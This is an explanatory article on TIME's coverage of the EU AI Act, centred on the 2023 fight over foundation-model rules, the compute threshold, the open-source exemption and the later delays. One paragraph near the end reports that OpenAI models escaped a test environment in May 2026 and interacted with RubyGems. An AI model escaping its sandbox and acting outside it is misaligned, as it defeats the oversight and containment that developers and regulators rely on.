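# Yasmeen Serhan and TIME's reporting on the EU AI Act

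## Yasmeen Serhan's work on AI and who covered the AI Act at TIME

Yasmeen Serhan is an American-British journalist who has worked for Reuters since January 2025. She was a London correspondent for TIME in 2023, when the European Union negotiated its law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the law has been in force since August 2024.

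TIME reported on the AI Act negotiations, but Serhan's colleagues wrote the magazine's AI policy reports whose authors are known. Serhan covered foreign affairs, and AI came up in that work twice, once in connection with elections and disinformation and once with the bombing of Gaza. No article on the AI Act with her byline has turned up.

### Career

Serhan comes from Los Altos, California, and studied international relations at the University of Southern California. According to a short alumni profile by USC Dornsife, the university's college of letters, arts and sciences, she first worked on the staff of The Atlantic, covering nationalist and populist politics in Europe and helping to set up the magazine's British bureau. She then moved to TIME's London office, and then to Reuters.

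Much of Serhan's work for The Atlantic looked at the United States from abroad. Defense One's *Author Archive* lists the Atlantic pieces that the defence news site republished, including one on allies who used the D-Day commemorations to send Donald Trump a message, one on Trump's quarrel with the British ambassador Kim Darroch, and one on what American police reformers could learn from other countries. In *Let's Talk*, an eMagazines profile from the pandemic years, Serhan recalled that when she moved from Washington to London, she was surprised by how closely people there followed the intrigues of the White House. She said the pandemic had taught her that "we don't have the capacity to just look inwards".

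Serhan's beat widened at TIME. Her author page, *Yasmeen Serhan*, describes it as foreign affairs, with an emphasis on the future of democracies and rising authoritarianism. The fifteen most recent articles on the page date from September to December 2024 and cover topics including Gaza, Trump's re-election, the exploding pagers in Lebanon and a jailed Iranian Nobel laureate. Judging by the headlines, one is about AI.

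Serhan is now digital features editor at Reuters, where she oversees recurring series that cover AI along with news, culture, sport and personal finance, according to USC Dornsife. Between November 2025 and June 2026, she posted on Bluesky mostly about city guides, money and interviews with cultural figures. She discussed AI's impact, among other topics, with the war photographer Lynsey Addario, and shared a Reuters interview in which the Sky News presenter Yalda Hakim talked about being targeted by a viral deepfake. None of the posts was about the AI Act.

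### Her signed work on AI

Serhan's earliest known piece on AI is a profile of Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's minister of digital affairs. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023), the first of the magazine's annual lists of that kind, credits the profile to Serhan. Tang's ministry publishes transcripts of the minister's meetings with journalists, including the interview for this profile. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Interview with TIME* is undated, but Serhan mentions in it that the list should appear in early September and that Britain is planning an AI conference, so the interview probably took place in the summer of 2023.

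The transcript is the best evidence of why Serhan, a foreign affairs writer, took an interest in AI. "I have a specific focus on democracy and authoritarianism," she told Tang, and she wanted to understand "both the possibilities and the threats that come from AI" for democracies. She asked what the risks and opportunities were, whether authoritarian governments could use AI against democracies, and how a government might use it to strengthen a democracy.

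Tang answered by describing what Taiwan calls democratic alignment. The first part is giving people access to AI systems that they can adjust to their own needs as well as use. The second is giving them a way to make complaints and demands. Citizens write and vote on statements about how AI should behave, software groups the answers into clusters of opinion, and participants in a day-long, in-person meeting turn them into norms that developers can train a model on. Serhan compared this to a digitised citizens' assembly. Tang accepted the comparison, but wanted the software to assist human facilitators and saw no need to rush to replace them.

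Serhan's only known remark on the AI Act came in her last substantial question. She asked how public feedback of this sort might shape the international debate, given that "the EU has its own sort of AI regulation bill" and the United States was considering rules of its own. She did not describe or judge the bill. Tang did not discuss it either, and replied that the EU, Britain, Japan and the United States had different visions of 2030 but could agree on the harms of the next twelve months, such as voice-clone scams and interference in the elections due in 2024.

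Her second known piece is much longer and came at the end of her time at the magazine. In *How Israel Uses AI in Gaza*, Serhan (2024) asked whether Israel's targeting software was setting a norm of warfare that would be hard to undo. One program, the Gospel, suggests buildings to strike, and another, Lavender, picks out suspected militants. The central facts came from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, whose investigation for +972 Magazine drew on six Israeli intelligence officers. Serhan quoted Abraham at length and included comments from a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, specialists in the law of war and in military technology, and a Red Cross adviser, as well as statements from the military and a US senator.

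Officers had told Abraham that they found themselves deferring to Lavender, although they knew that roughly 10% of its suggestions were wrong. One recalled spending about 20 seconds confirming a target. Experts call this automation bias, the presumption that a machine's output is right until shown otherwise. The legal scholar Adil Haque explained that the law forbids attacking a person without very strong evidence, while the software nudges an officer to start by assuming that the person is a lawful target. Abraham argued that a human who merely rubber-stamps the result is not supervising the system.

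Serhan reported the military's response that the tools help analysts review information and do not select targets on their own. She also reported that the military had not specifically disputed the error rate or the 20-second figure. She included a West Point scholar's point that more information could make strikes more accurate.

The article is about whether people who use AI still make the decisions that existing rules assign to them. It includes little about how the software works. The remedies it considers are treaties and a bill in the US Congress. It does not mention the AI Act, which could not have helped much because it exempts systems built solely for military use.

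TIME also credits Serhan as one of thirteen reporters on a later edition of the TIME100 AI, apparently the 2024 edition. The credits do not list who worked on which profile, so they do not link her to a particular one.

This list is short and may be incomplete. No article by Serhan has been found on the AI Act, the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, or European AI policy in general. But the recent articles on her author page begin nine months after the deal on the Act, so a piece from 2023 or early 2024 would be further back in the archive. The Atlantic, where she worked for years as a Europe reporter, could also have published one.

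### TIME's AI policy reporters

Going by the known bylines, TIME divided its AI coverage among several reporters. Billy Perrigo reported in April 2023 on technology companies' lobbying against parts of the AI Act, and covered the Bletchley summit that November. Astha Rajvanshi wrote in June 2023 about then British prime minister Rishi Sunak's ambition to make the country a leader in AI regulation. Will Henshall covered Sunak's onstage interview of Elon Musk after the summit.

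In *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, the magazine's editor in chief credited the year's main AI stories to much the same group: Perrigo, Henshall, Andrew R. Chow and Vera Bergengruen (Jacobs, 2023). Chow and Perrigo had written about generative AI for the February cover, Perrigo had travelled to India for a cover story on the workers who produce training data, and Henshall had charted the speed of AI progress. Jacobs does not mention Serhan, although she had a profile in the issue.

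TIME divided the profiles on the list in a similar way. It gave the profile of Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, to Perrigo, even though Serhan was in London and covered governments. Serhan profiled a minister known for experiments in democracy, which suited her beat better. The profile of Margrethe Vestager, then executive vice president of the European Commission, could be an exception. Vestager appears in the full list of names, which the Philippine newspaper Daily Tribune reprinted, but the author of her profile is unconfirmed. That profile would be closer to the AI Act than anything Serhan is known to have written.

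So there is no good reason to read TIME's account of the Act as Serhan's. She worked for the same employer as the people who wrote about AI policy, and for part of that time on the same project. She has not said what she thought of the law in any text that has surfaced.

### How the EU makes a law, and what ChatGPT did to this one

Three institutions make EU laws of this kind. The European Commission is the EU's executive, and it alone can formally propose most legislation. Voters directly elect the members of the European Parliament. The Council of the European Union brings together ministers from the 27 national governments. Parliament and the Council can both amend the Commission's proposal, and it becomes law only if both adopt the same text.

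Large countries carry particular weight in the Council. A law normally needs the support of 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four governments can block it if they represent more than 35%. France, Germany and Italy together have nearly half of the population, so when they circulated their joint paper in November 2023, they needed only one more partner to stop the AI Act.

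Parliament and the Council usually begin with different versions. They settle the differences in a trilogue, a series of closed meetings between a small team from Parliament, the government that holds the Council's rotating presidency, and the Commission. They work from a document with four columns. The first three hold the Commission's proposal, Parliament's version, and the Council's version, and the negotiators add compromises to the fourth as the talks go on. Between meetings, the presidency asks the other governments what they will accept. Any deal is provisional until Parliament and the Council have each voted for it.

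The Council settled its position on the AI Act in December 2022, and Parliament followed in June 2023. The trilogue started at once. Spain held the Council presidency for the second half of 2023 and wanted to finish before its term ended. Because the meetings were closed, reporters depended on leaked drafts and on participants who had their own reasons to talk.

The proposal on the table sorted AI systems by the risk of their use:

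| Category in the 2021 proposal | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring by public authorities | Ban |
| High risk | Software that ranks job applicants, scores exams or decides on credit | Risk management, data quality checks, documentation and human oversight |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, video games | No new duties; voluntary codes |

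A system's category depends much more on what it is for than on how it works or how capable it is. A program that sorts text could fall into the lowest-risk category when it filters email and into the high-risk category once a company sells it for sorting job applications. The approach resembles older European product safety rules. A manufacturer of lifts or toys knows what it is making, can foresee most of what might go wrong, and tests for that before selling the product.

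A foundation model does not fit this very well. It is a large AI model trained on broad data, such as much of the text on the internet. Others can adapt it to many uses by training it further on examples from their own field or just by writing instructions for it. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term in August 2021, four months after the Commission published its proposal. The final law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" instead.

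On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a model of this type. It could write a poem, correct a computer program or rank job applications, though OpenAI had not built it specifically for any of these tasks. Under the 2021 proposal, ChatGPT looked like a limited-risk chatbot. If another company turned the underlying model into a hiring tool, the high-risk duties would fall mainly on that company rather than OpenAI, even though OpenAI had chosen the training data and could inspect it, while the other company could not.

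Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) who then also sat on OpenAI's board, told TIME that large language models such as GPT-4 were difficult to fit into the AI Act because of the decision, years earlier, to build the law on "risk categories for different uses of AI". These models have no specific use, and Toner said that "they're not trained to do one specific thing". CSET's *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* reproduces her comments from TIME's lobbying report.

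*An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025), a law review article, describes the Act as a mixture of bans, risk regulation and self-regulation, with later provisions on general-purpose AI that "depart from this framework".

The Council's version of the AI Act, which ministers adopted six days after ChatGPT's release, already had a section on general-purpose AI, though it left the Commission to work out the details later. By the following June, with the chatbot in use all over Europe, Parliament wanted the law itself to set duties for the makers of foundation models. The two sides therefore entered the trilogue with different positions on a developer's obligations to the public before anyone has decided what to use a model for, an issue the original proposal had barely addressed.

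## The November 2023 dispute over foundation models

Will Henshall's TIME article *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*, published on November 22, 2023, reported that France, Germany and Italy wanted the makers of foundation models to regulate themselves. Henshall's author page at TIME confirms the byline, listing the article under a shorter headline with the same summary line. Negotiators had hoped to finish the AI Act on December 6.

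Henshall had seen the three governments' non-paper, an informal document that governments use to state a position in EU negotiations. Henshall had also seen a compromise that the Commission presented on November 19. Reuters and the Brussels news outlet Euractiv (2023) had already reported on the non-paper. Henshall also reported on the Commission's proposal, and two officials who had discussed it at a meeting on November 21 said they expected the talks to centre on it from then on.

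Most of the people Henshall quoted by name had spoken at public events or sent written statements. The German and French missions to the EU replied by email, as did Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French start-up Mistral AI. Italy's mission did not answer in time. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of Parliament, told TIME that giving smaller models almost no duties was "an absolute no go". She said this on November 14, before the non-paper existed, objecting to what the Council already seemed to want.

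### From rules for every model to a voluntary code

Four proposals were in play between June and late November:

| Date in 2023 | Proposal | Most foundation models | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Parliament's text | Binding duties | The same duties |
| October to early November | Two-tier approach | Transparency duties | Extra duties such as risk assessments and audits |
| November 18 | Franco-German-Italian non-paper | Model cards and codes of conduct, no penalties at first | The same |
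| November 19 | Commission's compromise | Model cards | A non-binding code and, in some accounts, official monitoring |

Parliament's version covered all foundation models, whatever their use. *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes what developers would have had to do. They would have had to account to the authorities for foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have had to disclose that the content was machine-generated and summarise the copyrighted material in their training data.

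The Council thought this too broad. A Parliament official told TIME that the Commission then came up with the two-tier approach, with light duties for most models and stricter ones for the most capable. Spain's presidency also contributed to the approach. According to Hub France IA (2024), a French industry association, the presidency circulated a three-tier version before the trilogue of October 24. That version would have identified "very capable" models by computing power and a third tier of widely used systems by their number of users.

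Kohn and van Neerven (2023) write in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* that Parliament dropped its plan for uniform rules at that meeting and that a deal on tiers seemed close. Spain's draft of November 5 required every developer to supply technical documentation and show compliance with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them in a public database, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits. The two sides still disagreed about who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the law taking effect, and Parliament wanted the definition in the law itself.

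France, Germany and Italy objected to any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting around November 10. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of Parliament Axel Voss, recalled giving the law "maybe 0% or 10% chance" that day. This was a reversal for France, whose Council presidency had proposed in May 2022 to regulate such models regardless of their use.

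Italy, France and Germany's non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), is about two pages long and proposes "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing a model's capabilities and limits. The card might include the number of parameters, the intended uses, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A new AI governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report one another's breaches to it. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could introduce them after an observation period and an impact assessment if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct the problem.

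Open Future, a think tank, called "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron in *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate*. That is slightly unfair, because developers would have had to publish the model card. But for an unspecified period, they would not have been fined for failing to do so.

The governments also rejected the two-tier approach in a single sentence, without giving a reason. This is puzzling because the stricter tier would have applied mainly to American companies. One explanation, from a Reuters story that ran as Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), is that the governments feared customers would trust smaller European developers less if binding rules applied only to large developers.

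The Commission answered within a day with a new version. Henshall wrote that it would only add a non-binding code of conduct for the most powerful models, which probably understates the proposal. According to Kohn and van Neerven, every developer would have to produce model cards, and those whose models posed a systemic risk, measured at first by computing power, would have extra monitoring duties. The proposal was still far weaker than what Parliament had voted for in June, and Henshall rightly called it a setback for Parliament.

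Parliament could not simply hold out for binding rules on models. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) pointed out that, with the three largest countries opposed, no qualified majority for such rules was in sight in the Council. If the talks ran past February 2024, the European elections could delay the law until 2025.

### The companies behind the governments' position

Mistral was founded in the spring of 2023 and had about twenty employees when the dispute broke out. TIME described Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022, as an owner and adviser of the company. O later told a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, under oath, that he had co-founded it. France's ethics authority had forbidden him to lobby his former colleagues in government, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). While still in office, O had told a conference in New York that "we need more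 regulation", even if European rules then differed from American ones.

By June 2023 O was campaigning against Parliament's text. He, the chairman of Airbus and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a founding partner of one of Mistral's investors, initiated an open letter that more than 150 executives signed. They warned of "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks", and of Europe falling behind the United States. In October O said the AI Act could "kill" Mistral. He and Mensch sat on a committee advising the French government on generative AI. Mensch told TIME that rules should "target applications, not infrastructure" and that he was happy regulators were "now realising it".

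Jonas Andrulis, the founder of the German company Aleph Alpha, appeared on a panel in October with Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, and said of regulation, "Use cases yes, but foundational technology not at all." Habeck worried that very large companies could cope with the Act while smaller ones such as Aleph Alpha struggled. He later said at the company's press conference on a $500 million funding round, "If Europe has the best regulation but no European companies, we haven't won much."

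The state government of Baden-Württemberg was also an Aleph Alpha customer, using the company's technology in its administration. Volker Wissing, the federal digital minister, hoped to bring the same system to the federal government. Corporate Europe Observatory counted twelve meetings between the company and ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023.

The campaign group says that the two start-ups "tipped the scales". Its evidence shows that they had access and that the governments came to use their arguments, but the governments also had their own motives. Emmanuel Macron had announced €500 million for AI "champions" in June, and Germany was nearly doubling its public funding for AI research. The best direct evidence of influence comes from Stanislas Polu, founder of Dust, another French AI start-up. After a dinner with Macron to which Mistral was also invited, Polu wrote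 that for the first time he had been able to say something one week and see the state announce a policy based on it the next.

Henshall described both companies and their political ties in detail, but wrote only that they "stand to benefit" from lighter rules. Five days later, Meyer (2023) was less detailed but blunter in a Fortune article, *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*. He thought the governments' motives were probably "a lot closer to home" than any fondness for American technology companies, and pointed to Aleph Alpha's funding from SAP and Bosch and to O's closeness to Macron.

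Meyer also mentioned lobbying by the creative industries, which Henshall left out. They wanted developers to disclose where their training data came from. Henshall is the better guide to the timing. Meyer called the three governments' move unexpected, but Henshall quoted Macron and the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, warning in October against heavy regulation, and reported that ministers from the three countries had met in Rome that month to agree on a common approach.

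### The American companies made the argument first

Seven months earlier, Billy Perrigo had reported for TIME on lobbying by Google and Microsoft, in the article that quoted Helen Toner on the Act's risk categories. Google had told the offices of EU commissioners in 2022 that general-purpose systems were "purpose neutral" and therefore not high-risk in themselves. Microsoft had co-signed an industry letter arguing that developers could not guess every product others might build on their software. On this view, the legal duties belonged to whoever put a model to a risky use. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, replied that the companies making the most important choices about how the models work would then escape scrutiny.

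Mensch and Andrulis were repeating an argument that Google had made before Mistral existed. But a minister in Paris or Berlin could present their interest as the national interest, an advantage Google lacked. Mensch also used the argument against the Americans, telling Henshall that regulating applications was "the only way to prevent US regulatory capture". He meant that incumbents could shape rules on models to suit themselves and keep challengers out.

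The American companies were still lobbying in the autumn, though Henshall wrote only one sentence about them. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 84 of the 97 meetings senior Commission officials held on AI in 2023 were with industry. In October Microsoft asked negotiators to regulate only the most capable models, while Google wanted them to reject the tier for advanced models.

In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that Mistral had been negotiating the partnership while lobbying to soften the law. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether the start-up had served as a front. Nobody has produced evidence that it did, and Mistral had its own reason to oppose rules on models because it sells them.

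### Should the law regulate models or uses?

Mensch compared foundation models to a programming language. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Mensch pointed out that people use the language C to write malware, and that the law bans malware but not C.

The analogy has a good case behind it. A model on a server harms no one until someone uses it, for example to reject a job applicant or defraud a pensioner, and how serious the harm is depends on that use. A regulator can test a hiring tool by checking whether it ranks equally qualified people differently. Deciding what tests a general model should have to pass is much harder, since its maker cannot list everything people will do with it. This is why the three governments objected to "un-tested norms". Fixed compliance costs are also a bigger burden for a company with twenty employees than for Google.

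Under the governments' plan to regulate uses, the Act would still have covered ChatGPT, as Meyer noted, but not the GPT-4 model beneath it. A company selling a high-risk hiring tool would still have had to test and document it, giving the company a reason to buy from a developer that supplied good information.

That last step is weak because a small buyer may have no power to demand anything. In *Why Europe Must Not Let AI Firms Put Profits Before People* (2023), an opinion piece for TIME, former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid argued that exempting foundation models would move legal and financial burdens onto start-ups with "neither the ability nor the resources to change the underlying models". She added that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, with 45,000 business members, wanted the models regulated. European small business was therefore on both sides of the dispute, since a few companies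 built models and thousands bought them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* answers the programming analogy more directly. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, argued that few other products can give people instructions for making malware or spreading a pathogen. Testing a model before release might stop it from giving that help, whereas a ban on malware punishes someone afterwards. The institute also argued that bias in the training data will affect every product built on a model, whatever the application developer does, and that some tests can only be run on the model itself.

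Voluntary codes drew most of the remaining criticism. The institute pointed out that the Commission could not stop X, formerly Twitter, from leaving the EU's code of practice on disinformation. Developers were already writing and publishing their own model cards, which Google researchers had introduced in 2019, without an outside check. Kaljulaid cited social media companies, which had known for years that their platforms harmed some young users and had not acted.

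In Parliament, Voss objected that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act". In March, however, he had opposed a plan to treat systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk by default, because it would cover harmless activities. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Agence Europe on November 15 that leaving the details to later decisions might break the deadlock but was "not the desired scenario" (*Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*).

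The case for regulating uses is strongest against Parliament's June text, which put the same duties on a start-up's first model as on GPT-4, and much weaker against a two-tier approach. Kaljulaid made this point too, arguing that the tiered approach was already a compromise and left room for challengers to grow without onerous duties. Toner had told Perrigo that even the people who create these models do not know everything they can do. That supports both sides, because it makes rules hard to write but is also a good reason to require testing.

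### O's warning and Mistral's later growth

Mistral survived the Act and grew. By March 2025 it had 200 employees, up from a few dozen a year earlier, and offices in Paris, London, San Francisco and Singapore, according to Fortune (2025). In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, reported that Samsung led the round and the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led it.

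O could reply that he had warned about a harsher law than the one Europe adopted. Mensch told Le Monde in early 2024 that the Act "in its final form" was "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis called it "fine" and credited improvements made late in the talks. We can't know how Parliament's June text would have affected Mistral, but it mainly required risk assessment, documentation and disclosure, and Mistral had raised €105 million within about a month of its founding. The work would have been a nuisance for a small team, but it seems unlikely that it would have put the company out of business.

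In a 2024 profile for TIME, Henshall noted that Mensch had argued for regulating how people use models instead of the models themselves. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'* that in March 2025 Mensch still thought the Act premature and too focused on technology, but said regulation was "in a workable state" and was not Europe's biggest problem. He named the fragmented European market and European companies' level of ambition in adopting AI as major challenges. The duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, so Mensch was judging rules that his company did not yet have to follow. The 2026 funding round is better evidence than his remarks, because the duties had applied for more than a year by then.

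## The December 2023 deal and how the final law was portrayed

The last trilogue began on Wednesday, December 6, 2023, the day negotiators had hoped to finish. The first session lasted 22 hours. Negotiators resumed on Friday morning and reached a deal shortly before midnight, according to *Europe reaches a deal on the world's first comprehensive AI rules* (2023), an Associated Press story carried by Michigan Public.

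Negotiators reached an early compromise on foundation models, despite opposition led by France. After the November dispute, these models had seemed among the subjects most likely to make the talks fail. Negotiators had more trouble agreeing on police use of face recognition. Parliament wanted to ban it in public places, but the governments secured exceptions for serious crimes such as terrorism.

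Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the talks for Euractiv, told Hendrix (2023) in *Europe Advances Its AI Act* that French and German ministers had asked earlier that week not to rush. He took this as a sign that the two countries did not want the law, but he did not expect them to vote against it.

At first, nobody outside the talks could check what the negotiators had decided. Some articles of the law had no agreed wording yet, and some of Bertuzzi's sources were too exhausted to remember details from twelve hours earlier. AP reported a maximum fine of 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, while Bertuzzi reported 6.5%. The final law set it at 7%.

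### The duties of model developers

The compromise kept the two-tier approach that France, Germany and Italy had rejected in November. Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from attack. In its online guide to the Act, the European Commission gives examples of such risks, such as models making chemical or biological attacks easier or escaping human control.

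The duty to inform other companies partly addresses Kaljulaid's complaint that start-ups would carry the legal burden for models they could not change. Start-ups still can't change the models, but a small company that builds a hiring tool no longer needs bargaining power to find out what the model can and cannot do.

The governments' non-paper would have largely replaced binding duties with codes of conduct. The deal kept the duties and gave codes a smaller role. A developer can follow an approved code of practice to show that it meets the duties, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the deal. If the developer of a model with systemic risk does not follow the code, it must show the Commission another way of complying.

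Lawyers disagree about whether these rules fit the rest of the Act. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* treats them as a departure from the Act's framework. *Regulating Foundation Models* describes them as only broadening the idea of risk, since a danger such as help with cyberattacks isn't tied to any single use. In *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) gives what may be the most useful description: the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

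### The threshold of 10^25 operations

Capability is hard to measure, so negotiators used the amount of computation in a model's training as a proxy. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (additions and multiplications).

For the usual kind of language model, researchers estimate the number with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

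Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Training a model with 100 billion (10^11) parameters on 10 trillion (10^13) tokens of text takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the threshold. The developer of the smaller model could also exceed the threshold without adding parameters, by training it on about 17 trillion tokens.

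Another method multiplies the computers' speed by the time they spend on training. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

Negotiators chose the threshold late. According to *Regulating Foundation Models*, they discussed values from 10^21 to 10^26, a 100,000-fold range. At 10^21, the stricter duties would have covered a tiny model with a billion parameters trained on 170 billion tokens. At 10^26, the duties would not have covered even the 400-billion-parameter model above.

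A second, much lower threshold helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission set it in guidelines it published in July 2025, two weeks before the duties took effect. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives it as 10^23 operations, for models that can generate text, audio, images or video. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens would just exceed it.

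The computing power used to train a model is only loosely related to its capabilities. *Regulating Foundation Models* points out that smaller models trained on more and better data could already outperform larger ones in 2023, so a fixed threshold would become less useful over time. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold or use criteria such as the number of users to designate a model below it. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced and ask the Commission to drop the label.

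The definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to the most capable models, which is a problem no threshold can fix. *Regulating Foundation Models* raises the question of whether this leaves out harms that smaller models also cause, even when those harms become systemic. Biased output could be one example, since a weak model can produce it too and may have millions of users.

### The open-source exemption

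Under Article 53 of the Act, developers who publish their models freely have fewer duties. To qualify, they must use a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute the model, and they must publish its parameters and information about its architecture and use.

| Duty | Most general-purpose models | Open-source models without systemic risk | All models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
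| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The exemption lifts the two duties about making a model understandable to others, since anyone can download and examine an open model. The other two duties remain because the parameters do not show what text a developer trained the model on or whether the developer respected copyright.

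The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, because openness does not make a dangerous model safe. The Act's preamble also says that compliance measures may be harder to apply after an open release. A company can change or switch off a model it offers only through its own website, but it cannot do this to copies people have downloaded. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model in the example above would therefore have every duty in the table, whatever the model's licence.

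GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and other organisations had asked in July 2023 for rules that took account of open-source development. Mistral also stood to gain from the exemption, since it had released its first model under a free licence that September. It is less clear who opposed the exemption in the talks. It excluded models with systemic risk, which suggests that some negotiators did not trust openness as a safeguard, but it attracted little comment in the first reports of the deal.

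### How officials, the press and campaigners described the deal

On the night of the deal, Thierry Breton, then the European commissioner for the internal market, wrote "Historic!" He added that the EU was the first continent to set clear rules for AI (statement reproduced in Futuribles' *The European Union agrees on AI Act*). *European regulators agree to landmark regulation of AI tools like ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023) reports that he also said the law balanced innovation with the rights of people and companies. Parliament's negotiator Brando Benifei told AP that the result was "very very good" despite some compromises.

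The Act was the first AI law only in a qualified sense. Bertuzzi called it the first in the Western world and mentioned that China already had one. The claim in AP's headline depends largely on the word "comprehensive", which fits because the Act covers everything from toys to chatbots.

The Economist's *Europe, a laggard in AI, seizes the lead in its regulation* was less enthusiastic. Much of its criticism is in the headline, and the line below calls the law "a bit of a mixed bag". But the article praises the preparation, which started in 2018 with public consultations and a 52-member expert group. When the Commission published a white paper in 2020, 1,250 groups and individuals commented on it.

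Industry groups complained that the deal was rushed. In the Fortune newsletter *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*, Meyer (2023) reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, claimed negotiators had sacrificed "future-proof AI legislation" for a quick deal and predicted an "exodus" of European AI companies and talent. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by large technology companies, thought lawmakers should have paused until they understood what they were regulating. But Meyer also quoted a representative of European AI entrepreneurs who expected the provisions for smaller companies to strengthen the continent's start-ups.

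The Economist and the CCIA were both partly right. The Act as a whole had taken more than five years, but negotiators put together the rules on foundation models in a few months and added the threshold near the end.

Consumer and digital rights groups thought the law was too weak. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told Meyer that it left products such as virtual assistants "basically unregulated". European Digital Rights objected that the EU was legalising live face recognition in public for the first time, even if only for limited purposes. Daniel Leufer of Access Now told AP that "huge flaws" would remain in the text whatever Parliament had won.

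These groups mostly talked about surveillance and consumer products, while the CCIA talked about costs. Meyer mentions the duties for foundation models but quotes no one who objects to them specifically. The reactions include little about the outcome of the November dispute.

No TIME article on the deal has turned up to compare with Henshall's November report, which warned that the law could become softer. It is also unclear who, if anyone, covered Parliament's final vote in March 2024 for the magazine. Henshall's warning was sound when he gave it. The final law is weaker than Parliament's June text but much stronger than the non-binding code he described.

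### The model rules arrived on time and the rules on uses did not

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, as planned. Independent experts had submitted a code of practice to the Commission three weeks earlier. PPC Land (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic signed it and Meta refused.

For the first year, the Commission could not fine developers who ignored these duties. In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission later admitted OpenAI had not filed the incident report the Act required.

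The older part of the law has had more trouble. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament approved the final version on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to its press release on the vote (2026). The Council approved it on June 29, and the changes entered into force on July 27.

The main change is a delay to the high-risk rules, which will apply to software that ranks job applicants or decides on credit from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Lawmakers explain in the preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". Europe's standards bodies had missed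 deadlines in April and August 2025. Marcelin notes that they had published one of the standards by October 2026.

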